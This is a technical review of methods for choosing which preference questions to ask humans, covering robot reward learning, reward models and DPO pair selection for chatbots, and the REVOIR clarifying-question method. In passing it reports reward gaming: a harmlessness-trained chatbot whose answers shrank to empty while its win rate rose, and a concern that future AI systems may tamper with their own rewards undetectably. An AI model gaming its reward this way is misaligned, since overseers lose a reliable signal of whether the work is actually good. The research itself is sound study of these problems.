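Lindner and colleagues considered asking directly which policy is best, but the system would have to keep a probability for every possible policy, which is usually infeasible. It might also use many questions to choose between two almost equally good policies. By looking instead at the difference in reward between policies, the system concentrates on choices where a mistake could lose a lot of reward.

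The experiments tested the method on two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated 20 short clips of movement.

| Way of choosing questions | Regret, swimmer | Regret, ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

IDRL found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall. It first asked about places near the start, then about places further along the corridor as the robot learned to reach them. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor.

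This took about 40 hours of computing, compared with two or three for the simpler methods, mostly because the system had to keep computing new policies. In a driving simulator, IDRL did only slightly better than ordinary information gain. Across standard movement tasks, with 1,400 simulated comparisons in each, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions in a few.

Bajgar and colleagues' experiments help explain when the distinction matters. Their system asked an expert for demonstrations instead of ratings. On a 10-by-10 grid where the agent always started in one of two places, they tested a method that looked for errors in the agent's policy, giving more weight to squares the agent would visit often. It reached zero regret by the 50th question and did much better than a method designed to learn the reward function. Without the weighting, it did no better than the reward-learning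 method. On an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two approaches performed about equally well. So most of the benefit seems to come from not asking about places the agent will rarely go.

*Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) takes this idea further by selecting which rewards to ask for based on how much they improve the policy, without learning a reward function.

### When the surroundings change

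Asking only about the current decision could bring back Alice's problem. If the $7 flight is the best in the sample under every plausible reward function, IDRL has no reason to ask about overnight flights, and the assistant may buy a bad one next time. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a method designed for one environment may not produce a reward function that works in others, and they suggest looking for one that leads to good policies across many environments. Ellis and colleagues' method also requires the designer to anticipate what will matter.

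*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for choosing the environments in which the system learns. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward function, then favours those that provide new information relevant to the best policy in the places where the system will eventually work. An error about overnight flights would matter a lot if many of the assistant's future choices involved them, even if the current choice didn't.

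In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the system can redesign the environment it asks about. It draws varied reward functions from its belief, works out the best movement for each, and looks for the most informative pair of movements to show the person. At the same time, it searches for changes to the environment that would make the comparison more informative. For a delivery robot, it might change part of the map from grass to gravel, and for a robot arm, it might move objects around on a table. The system can therefore ask about features that never appeared in the original environment, as long as the designer has made those features something it can change.

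### What happened with real people

The original experiments with all three methods used simulated users. A simulated user has one fixed reward function, never gets tired and never misunderstands a video. Mindermann and colleagues assumed that people would answer long lists as accurately as short ones. They called this assumption unrealistic and left later studies to test whether people can choose well between reward functions. Reddy and colleagues' simulated user labelled states with the true reward function, so their tests don't show whether a person could understand the stranger scenes.

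Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried ReQueST with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). An agent had to collect apples in a simulated 3D world without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world so that the system could learn to simulate it. Giving feedback took another ten hours, first on 500 random sequences and then on 200 that the system had generated to have high or low predicted reward. The ReQueST agent behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often than one trained by ordinary trial and error, which fell off the edge at least 900 times before it learned not to. With ReQueST, the only falls during training were contractors' mistakes while exploring. But the ReQueST agent collected only two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

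With the original study's simple labels of good, unsafe and neutral, the agent barely managed to collect one apple, partly because only about 10 of the 500 random sequences showed anyone collecting one. Rahtz and colleagues got better results by having a contractor draw a curve showing how well things were going at each moment. They told the contractor to base the curve on the distance to the nearest apple and to mark danger as negative. As in Merker and colleagues' user study, the contractor was conveying an assigned goal, not a personal wish.

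Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* that ReQueST's search is slow and keeps the person waiting through many rounds. In their method, the person generates the behaviour instead of the system, by driving a car for a few minutes in the learned simulator, where a crash does no harm. The system then picks random pairs of clips from these drives and asks which is better and why. If the person prefers one clip because the other is unsafe, the system can give that preference more weight than an ordinary one, for example 1 instead of 0.75.

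In experiments with real users, this took much less computing than other ways of producing clips, and it sometimes led to better driving. Asking for reasons could make the car safer in the respects people mentioned, though it sometimes made performance or other kinds of safety worse. Here the person has to imagine the situations, so the method works only if they think to try the dangerous ones, and Alice, who forgot about overnight flights, might not.

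In Tung and colleagues' user study, participants reported less mental effort with the redesigned environments and preferred the new method to earlier ones. Even so, a model of how people answer can fail to account for features they ignore. The standard noisy choice model assumes that a person weighs every feature of both options, so if Alice looked only at the prices, it would treat her choice as evidence about overnight flights as well. Merker and colleagues instead give each feature its own reliability in each question.

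All these methods also assume that a person can recognise a bad outcome. Reddy and colleagues doubt that this assumption would hold for running a public transport system or planning a long course of drug treatment, where the effects of a decision may take years to appear. Rahtz and colleagues expect it to fail if future AI systems find ways to tamper with their own rewards that people can't detect.

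## Choosing which answers people compare when training language models

Chatbot developers choose comparisons on a much larger scale than robot builders do. They first train a language model to predict text, then to imitate good example answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators compare pairs of the model's own answers. Liu and colleagues explain that developers often build the reward model by taking a pretrained language model, removing its output layer and adding a "head", a small component that outputs a single score. They fit the scores to the annotators' choices using the noisy choice model. When developers then train the chatbot to get higher scores, they penalize it for moving too far from its starting point, which makes reward hacking less likely.

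Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the labelled pairs. It treats the chatbot's own probabilities as a reward:

reward(answer) = τ log [P_now(answer) / P_start(answer)] + a constant for each prompt

Training raises this quantity for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The number τ controls how close the chatbot stays to its starting point.

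With either method, developers must decide which prompts to use and which pairs of answers people should label. They commonly generate a few answers per prompt and have people label one pair or every pair. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, point out that generating an answer costs much less than a human label, so it may be better to generate many answers per prompt (sixteen make 120 possible pairs) and label only the most informative pairs.

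### Early attempts

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose which pairs of video clips to ask people about by measuring disagreement among reward models. People watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The system trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of people's answers. It then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, used each model to predict which clip a person would pick, and asked about the pairs where the predictions varied most.

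To test the rule of choosing by disagreement, Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random choice, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing at random. They called the rule a "crude approximation" and suggested that the expected value of information would be a better criterion.

Collecting labels throughout training mattered more. When all the labels came from the beginning, the reward model was trained only on the agent's early behaviour. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies continued indefinitely. *LEMUR* (2026) also found only a modest benefit from picking the most uncertain pairs in simulated control tasks. The amount of behaviour shown in each question mattered significantly more.

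Needing fewer labels isn't always worth the extra computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage. At those prices, a rule that halved the labels but doubled the computing would have cost more overall. Saving labels is worth more when they have to come from doctors or other experts, whose time is more expensive.

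Language models added another difficulty. Developers send annotators large batches of comparisons, because retraining a large model after every answer would be too expensive. If a system scores each pair separately, the top of its list may be full of near-duplicates. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, identify this as one reason why an earlier attempt by Gleave and Irving found no benefit over random choice. Their own method adds a bonus for variety:

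score(pair) = estimated information gain + λ × entropy of the prompts chosen so far, including this one

Entropy here measures how widely the prompts are spread across different kinds of text, and λ sets the weight of the bonus. The system recalculates the bonus after adding each pair to the batch, so a second prompt much like the first scores lower.

Melo and colleagues tested this on existing labels from people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. To predict people's judgements equally well, the reward model needed 33% fewer labels than with random choice on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, a kind of text it hadn't trained on. Choosing pairs by information gain without the bonus did lead to redundant pairs. The study tested the reward model but didn't use it to train a chatbot.

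### A reward model that knows where it is unsure

A 50/50 prediction from a single reward model doesn't show whether the question is like the earlier coin-toss question or the clear one. Using an ensemble, or group, of reward models makes it possible to tell the two apart, but training 100 copies of a model with billions of parameters would be very expensive. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, developed at Google DeepMind, that attaches many small networks to one large one.

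The large network reads a prompt and an answer and converts them into a list of numbers. A main head turns that list into the system's best estimate of the reward. There are also 100 add-ons, each made of two small networks. One, the prior network, has random weights that never change. The other, the differential network, learns from the labels. Each add-on gives a slightly different version of the reward:

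reward_z = main estimate + prior_z + differential_z, for z = 1 to 100

All 100 differential networks train on the same labels. For answers similar to those already labelled, each one learns to cancel its partner's random effect, so the 100 versions give similar predictions. For unfamiliar answers, the random effects remain, so the predictions differ more. The add-ons increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

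The chatbot writes sixteen answers to a prompt. For every pair of answers, each version of the reward model predicts how likely the person is to prefer one over the other. The system then asks about the pair for which these probabilities have the highest variance across versions. If half the versions predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they all predict 50%, or all predict 90%, it is zero. So, like information gain, this rule gives coin-toss and known-answer questions a score of zero.

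In one example, the task was to say whether a comment about getting water from food was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning, so a choice between them provides information.

### What Google DeepMind measured and what it projected

Asghari and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. They collected one comparison for each of 200,000 prompts, in batches of 64, on subjects such as writing, coding and science. They used a simulator in place of people to choose between answers. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had been trained on real human feedback, scored each answer. The simulator turned the two scores into a probability using the noisy choice model, then drew a choice at random.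 The same simulator later judged how often the trained chatbot's answers beat those of the original on 1,000 new prompts.

The study compared four ways of training:

| Method | Whose answers the judge compares | How the system picks the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original chatbot's, throughout | At random |
| Periodic | Those of a chatbot retrained after every 25,600 labels | At random |
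| Online | Those of a chatbot updated after every 64 labels | At random from sixteen answers |
| Information-directed | Those of a chatbot updated after every 64 labels | By highest variance among sixteen answers |

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate the offline method reached with 200,000, a measured saving of a little over tenfold.

The much larger figure of 1,000-fold is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's results,

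win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and the fit determines a and b. According to these curves, the information-directed method with one million labels would match the offline method with one billion. That extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the number of labels in the experiment, and over such a distance a small error in b would change the answer enormously.

Selection also accounts for only part of the measured saving. The online method already has the advantage that Christiano and colleagues found in Atari, because the labels keep up with the chatbot's changing behaviour. Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse with an "affirmative nudge". Their training normally makes an answer more likely if its predicted chance of beating the other answer is above one half, and less likely if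 below. The nudge adds a small positive amount to this training signal every time.

The fairest test of selection therefore compares the two methods that update after every batch, since both use the nudge and differ mainly in how they pick the pair. The one that chooses by variance did better. Asghari and colleagues say online learning and selection each produced large gains, but the tenfold figure combines them. They also say they didn't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

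### Choosing answers that are far apart

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine rules for choosing pairs of answers and found that seeking uncertainty was one of the worst for DPO. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 openly available language models, ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters. An ensemble of small networks estimated each answer's reward and how uncertain that estimate was. After a rule picked a pair, the language model Qwen 3 235B judged which was better.

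Their two new rules are designed to pick pairs of answers that differ widely in quality. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each answer from that answer's range of uncertainty and takes the answer with the highest score. It then draws new scores and takes the answer with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest quality gap that the uncertainty ranges allow.

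The researchers used the resulting data to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with DPO and to train a new reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model for seven of the rules. The chatbot's score, an average over four tests, started at 0.506, and the reward model's score started at 0.290.

| Pair chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
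| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain (InfoMax) | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst after judging all of them (MaxMin) | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| A large Qwen model's answer and a small one's (DeltaQwen) | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

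Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs, hence the headline saving of five-sixths. Much of the difference comes from one of the four tests, in which another AI model judges chat answers. Without that test, DRTS still has a larger average gain than random pairs, 0.083 compared with 0.036.

The judge's scores, from 1 to 5, help explain the ranking. The preferred and rejected answers differed by an average of 2.8 points with DRTS, 1.0 with random choice, 0.5 with InfoMax and 0.3 with DTS. InfoMax mostly picked answers from small, old models, whose quality was hard to predict, so the chatbot often learned to imitate the better of two mediocre answers. DTS picked two excellent answers, but they differed too little for DPO to learn much from them.

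DeltaQwen produced the best chatbot even though it uses no judge and assumes that the large model's answer is always better. This is awkward for anyone who wants to learn human values this way, because the gains from large gaps may come less from learning what the judge prefers than from giving DPO clear examples of good and bad answers. However, DeltaQwen did much worse with two alternatives to DPO, and its data produced a poor reward model, which suggests that actual judgements are still needed.

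Active selection also helped less when training reward models. They needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match the full dataset, and random selection was competitive. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, DRTS and DeltaUCB improved the reward model by averages of 0.277 and 0.282, almost exactly what random pairs had achieved in the main comparison. The two tests may have used different settings, but the evidence for an advantage looks much weaker for reward models than for DPO.

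### When random choice did as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), active selection had no consistent advantage over random choice. The researchers trained four chatbots, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using an online form of DPO that compares each chatbot's current answers. The chatbots learned to be harmless, be helpful or follow instructions, from 10,000 examples in each case. The judges were three reward models and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

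The active method first picks the prompts whose answers have the highest entropy, meaning that the chatbot spreads its probability over many possible replies. It then picks the pairs of answers to those prompts that differ most in the DPO reward defined earlier.

Oh and colleagues compared active selection with random choice in 27 combinations of task, judge and chatbot, running each method three times. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. With the largest model and the full GPT-5 as judge, the chatbot trained using random choice beat the original in 54.7% of comparisons, and the one trained using active selection did so in 49.0%. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Each cycle of collecting labels and updating the chatbot took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it.

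Models with high win rates were also sometimes seriously damaged. In one run meant to make a chatbot harmless, its answers grew shorter until they were all empty, while its win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured general ability on seven standard tests. When they trained the smallest Gemma model for harmlessness with two of the weaker judges, random choice reduced its average accuracy by about 10 percentage points with one judge and 12 with the other, while active selection left it almost unchanged.

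They suggest that active selection may stabilise fragile training. But when one of the same judges was used to train a Llama model to follow instructions, accuracy fell by 9 points with active selection and rose by 1 with random selection. Each method had only three runs, so a single collapse can produce a difference this large.

### How far the results conflict

The three studies trained models of similar size, so size explains little of the disagreement. It also means that none of them shows what would happen with the largest models. The number of labels doesn't explain it either, since Melikidze and colleagues found large gains with 10,000 pairs or fewer. There are bigger differences in what each study compared:

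| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot trained | 9 billion parameters | 8 billion | 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Source of answers | The chatbot itself | 30 other models | The chatbot itself |
| Best or only active rule | Disagreement in an ensemble | Large gap in quality, allowing for uncertainty | Varied answers, then a large gap |
| Use of the labels | Separate reward model | Mainly DPO | DPO |
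| Baseline for the main result | Offline training with random pairs | Random pairs and fixed rules | Online training with random pairs |
| Judge | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen 3 235B | Three reward models and the GPT-5 family |

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule, and their result is stronger evidence against that rule than against active selection in general. They call the rule uncertainty-based, but it doesn't measure uncertainty about what the judge wants. A request for a poem can have many different answers even if the system knows the user's taste perfectly. The rule's second step favours pairs for which the chatbot already predicts a clear winner, much like the earlier question about landing safely.

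Melikidze and colleagues got good results from large gaps in quality, because they could pair an excellent answer from one model with a terrible one from another. A single chatbot's answers to the same prompt are likely to be closer in quality, so searching for the best and worst may help less. Oh and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a modern chatbot's own answers are informative enough for random pairs to work well.

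It is less clear why choosing by uncertainty helped at Google DeepMind but failed for Melikidze and colleagues. A likely reason is that DPO uses each labelled pair both to learn what the judge prefers and to show the chatbot what to imitate. Asghari and colleagues largely separate the two. Their system asks about the most uncertain pair and uses the judge's choice to improve the reward model. It then also trains the chatbot on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest, so it can learn from uncertain pairs and still give the chatbot clear examples. The uncertain answers also all come from the current chatbot, so choosing by uncertainty can't fill the data with the output of weaker models.

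This separation may also help explain why Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend comparing answers that are close in reward instead of far apart. They want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. Suppose it estimates the difference in reward between two answers as 3, give or take 2, and between two others as 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but the winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule selects the second pair, because its range includes zero. They leave open how much this improves the final chatbot, and ranking two nearly equal answers wrongly may do little harm.

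Han and colleagues instead choose pairs according to how much the labels should improve the final chatbot. They choose all the pairs before collecting any labels. This suits companies that send annotators large batches, but it means the method can't use early answers to choose later pairs. In DPO experiments on film reviews and conversations with an assistant, the method consistently needed fewer labels than common selection rules.

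The amount of computation selection requires also depends on the system. Oh and colleagues' twentyfold slowdown came from generating extra answers and calculating scores for them. At Google DeepMind, the online method with random pairs already generated sixteen answers per prompt, so choosing among them added only the small add-on networks. A slow selection rule makes little sense when an AI judge can label more pairs cheaply, but it might be worthwhile if each label took a specialist ten minutes.

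### Judges that aren't people

All three 2026 studies used AI judges, so the savings they report are in simulated labels. Melikidze and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time on one benchmark, which is within the 60% to 75% range that Melo and colleagues report for typical agreement between people. But an AI judge applies one fairly consistent standard, while human annotators may disagree because they want different things. With human annotators, a system that chooses questions by uncertainty could therefore ask many questions about disagreements that no single reward function can resolve.

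People also make mistakes that the noisy choice model doesn't predict, such as clicking the wrong button when one option is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. In all but one of their robot tasks, labels from real people ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. In the remaining task, people's labels were more useful because the instructions told them to favour a robot that stayed upright.

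Asghari and colleagues expect AI systems' answers to become too complex for people to compare. They suggest that an AI could help by presenting the comparison differently, for example by giving a reason why one answer is better and asking the person to check that reason.

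## REVOIR: an assistant that weighs a question against acting

An assistant has to decide whether to ask a question and which question to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). At each turn, the assistant estimates how well things will turn out if it asks a question first and if it acts now, then does whichever looks better. The method works with an existing language model without further training.

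### One reward for the person and the machine

REVOIR builds on the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines as a cooperative game between a person and a machine. Both receive the same reward, set by the person's reward function. The person knows this function, but the machine starts with only a belief about it. Each sees what the other does.

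The machine does well only if the person does, so it has a reason to ask what the person wants, even without the bonus for asking that some training methods provide. Sharing the person's reward is different from copying their desires. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that this person wants coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself.

The person also has a reason to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might infer a strong preference from this and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but a robot that infers that the person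 values the two almost equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The user's best action therefore depends on what the assistant believes and how it will interpret that action, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) sets out formally. This makes assistance games hard to solve. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that most earlier work used small grid worlds with at most about ten possible reward settings, whereas its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. REVOIR simplifies the problem by assuming a fixed model of how the user responds, so only the assistant has to plan. It also looks only one question ahead.

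### From a request to a decision

One of the ambiguous questions used to test REVOIR was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. The assistant handles such a question like this:

1. It lists up to five things the user might mean, each written as a sentence.
2. It scores each possible intention from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, then scales the scores so that they add up to 1. These weights are its belief.
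3. It drafts five clarifying questions. For each one, it plays a user with each intention in turn and writes the answer that user would give.
4. After each simulated answer, it updates the weights, drafts the reply it would then give the user, and scores that reply against the possible intentions. The average score is the value of asking the question.
5. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing an answer.
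6. It compares the best question with acting now, and asks only if asking has the higher value. After a real answer, it starts again from step 1.

If the user can correct a wrong reply, the assistant also simulates the correction and its own second attempt, and counts both when it estimates the value of acting.

The scores in step 2 stand in for the probabilities that Bayes's rule requires. A language model can calculate how probable the user's words would be under each intention, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that these probabilities often depend on irrelevant details such as typos and text length.

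### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email "the March report" to a client, and two files match. The assistant gives the sales report a probability of 0.6 and the expenses report 0.4. Sending the right file is worth 1 and sending the wrong one 0. Each question or correction subtracts 0.1, and the user always answers accurately.

| What the assistant does | Calculation | Expected result |
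|---|---|---|
| Asks, then sends the right file | 1 − 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sends the sales report, with no chance of correction | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 | 0.6 |
| Sends the sales report, and the user corrects any mistake | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) | 0.96 |

If the first email is final, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 90% sure which file the user means. If the user can correct a mistake, acting is better, because a question always carries a penalty of 0.1, while a correction carries that penalty only in the 40% of cases where the assistant picks the wrong file. Asking is better again if the penalty for a correction is more than 0.25, perhaps because the user has to write an apology to the client.

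Now suppose the sales report contains confidential figures, and sending it by mistake does irreversible harm worth −5. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4. Letting the user correct the mistake raises this only to −1.04, since the client has already seen the figures. The assistant should now ask unless it is more than 98.3% sure.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' definition of the game allows a penalty for giving the user the wrong action. But neither of their tests included one, and they penalized only words or questions. The tests therefore don't show whether REVOIR becomes suitably careful when a mistake would do lasting harm.

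### Ambiguous questions

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions with a separate reference answer for each possible meaning. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the set with 200 questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a version with 2,000 and tested on 200 of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated a user with one meaning in mind and also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The assistant's first answer was final in one setting, while in the other the user could correct it up to five times.

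Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with REIGN, a variant that has the same belief and the same costs but values a question by its expected information gain. REIGN can therefore keep asking questions that change no decision, like the earlier one about porridge. REVOIR's calculation would also produce exactly the expected information gain if questions were free and REVOIR scored an outcome by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the user's true intention.

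The main competitor was ReAct, a common way of prompting a model to write down a thought before each action. A sampling version of ReAct generates several responses, takes a vote on whether to ask or answer, and uses a judge to pick the best of the winning kind. These are the results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta:

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
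|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, small word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REIGN, small word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR, large word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, large word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| ReAct with 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 | 7.2 | 0.552 |

The word budget is how much the user will read and write before it becomes a burden. With a small budget and a final answer, REVOIR and REIGN asked questions at about the same rate, and REVOIR's answers were slightly better. With a large budget, REIGN asked nine questions and scored lower than REVOIR, which asked six.

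The scores are close together, and REVOIR's main advantage is that it bothers the user less. Plain ReAct scored slightly higher than REVOIR on the small budget but needed about twice as many questions and corrections. When the first answer was final, ReAct with 20 samples got the best score, but it processed more than three times as much text as any REVOIR setting. Answering immediately scored 0.495, and a model that already knew the right answer scored 0.619. REVOIR's best result in that setting closed just under half the gap.

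REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections became possible. On the large budget, its questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6. With 1.3 corrections, the user stepped in 3.9 times in total, still less often than before. On the small budget, it asked half as many questions, but the total including corrections rose slightly. REIGN's total rose at every budget.

To save computation, REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely intention. This gives the correct value, 0.4, in the email example. But the estimate can overvalue acting. If the assistant answered the Santa question by naming both actors, nobody would need to correct it, yet the formula would still add credit for a second attempt.

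Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often gave that kind of answer. When asked about Santa, it listed actors from four versions of the story. With reasoning turned on, it scored higher when it answered without asking anything than with any of the methods that asked questions, partly because the judge didn't penalise long answers. For a factual question, covering every meaning can be a reasonable alternative to asking. That wouldn't work for the email, because sending both files would expose the confidential one.

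### Breakfast the way the user likes it

The second test, from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), was a simulated kitchen where an assistant does eight breakfast tasks, such as making an omelette, for 16 invented users. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and five or six of them matter in a typical task. A user simulator answers the assistant's questions. The score is the share of relevant preferences the assistant satisfies. If it fails to make the toast, for example, every preference about toast counts as violated.

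Patel and colleagues also trained a model to ask questions. A "teacher" that could see the user's preferences chose the right action, and the "student" suggested a question that might have led it to the same choice. Questions that made the teacher's action sufficiently more probable became training examples. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with this fine-tuned policy, using the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows results for users who weren't in the training data or the examples.

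| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Sees the user's preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

For users who were in the training data or the examples, REVOIR reached 58.8% and the fine-tuned policy 44.1%. The headline comparison is based on these results: REVOIR reaches 56 to 59%, against 44% for the fine-tuned policy, while asking about a fifth as many questions.

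The comparison favours REVOIR in some ways. Its examples were the true preference lists of 12 users, so in the 58.8% result the current user's own list was among them. The fine-tuned policy was trained without a penalty for asking, so it had no incentive to ask fewer questions. But REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other methods could ask along the way. Even without examples, it beat the fine-tuned policy by 6.6 percentage points for new users.

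Much of this improvement came from how the system represented its belief. The results above are for a version that gives each of 16 possible preferences its own probability. Another version used the same rule for asking but weighed six complete preference lists against each other. Without examples, it satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. Choosing questions by their value helps only if the belief is good enough to show which answers would matter. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues didn't test REIGN in the kitchen, so it's unclear how much of REVOIR's advantage there comes from using the value of information instead of information gain.

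An assistant that asked before every action did worse than REVOIR with examples, even though it asked about ten times as many questions. Patel and colleagues found that it wasted questions on things it could check for itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning helps a model work out when to ask, by running ReAct with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers attribute this to the models using the extra reasoning to improve their answer instead of considering whether they need to know more.

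These are all small models, but *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) describes a related failure in large reasoning models given maths problems with essential information missing. Even when explicitly told to ask for the missing information, they asked only about half the time, and less often on harder problems. When they did ask, their questions usually identified the gap accurately, so the models may detect that something is missing and still continue without it.

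*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no significant overall relationship between reasoning effort and the quality of models' probability estimates, though larger models generally made better ones. So more reasoning wouldn't necessarily give REVOIR a better belief either.

### Would real users answer and correct like this?

Both tests used simulated users, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name trials with real people as an important next step. To check the simulator in the first test, they asked nine people to read finished conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 conversations, but they rejected only eight of the 18 answers it had rejected. In some of the other ten, the answer looked fine but conflicted with what the simulated user was supposed to have meant.

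This limits how far corrections can replace questions, since people can't correct a mistake they don't notice. If the user in the email example noticed only half the mistakes, sending the file would be worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.78, and the assistant should ask first. Acting is better only if the user notices more than 83% of mistakes.

In another check, the simulated user answered 20% of questions with remarks like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still had the highest scores when the first answer was final. But real users differ from simulated ones in other ways too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer service tasks. The simulators were too polite and cooperative, and gave too much information at the start. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time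 with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. On an index of similarity to human users, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 out of 100, while people compared with each other scored 92.7.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A method tuned to simulated users might therefore misjudge a question's value more often for some groups than for others.

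### Looking one question ahead

Like any system that looks only one question ahead, REVOIR can stop asking too early. Suppose the user's request could refer to either of two reports and either of two clients, with all four combinations equally likely. The right combination is worth 1 and the others 0, so acting now is worth 0.25 on average. If each question settles only one of the two points and reduces the total by 0.3, asking once is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so REVOIR would act without asking. But asking both questions would be worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

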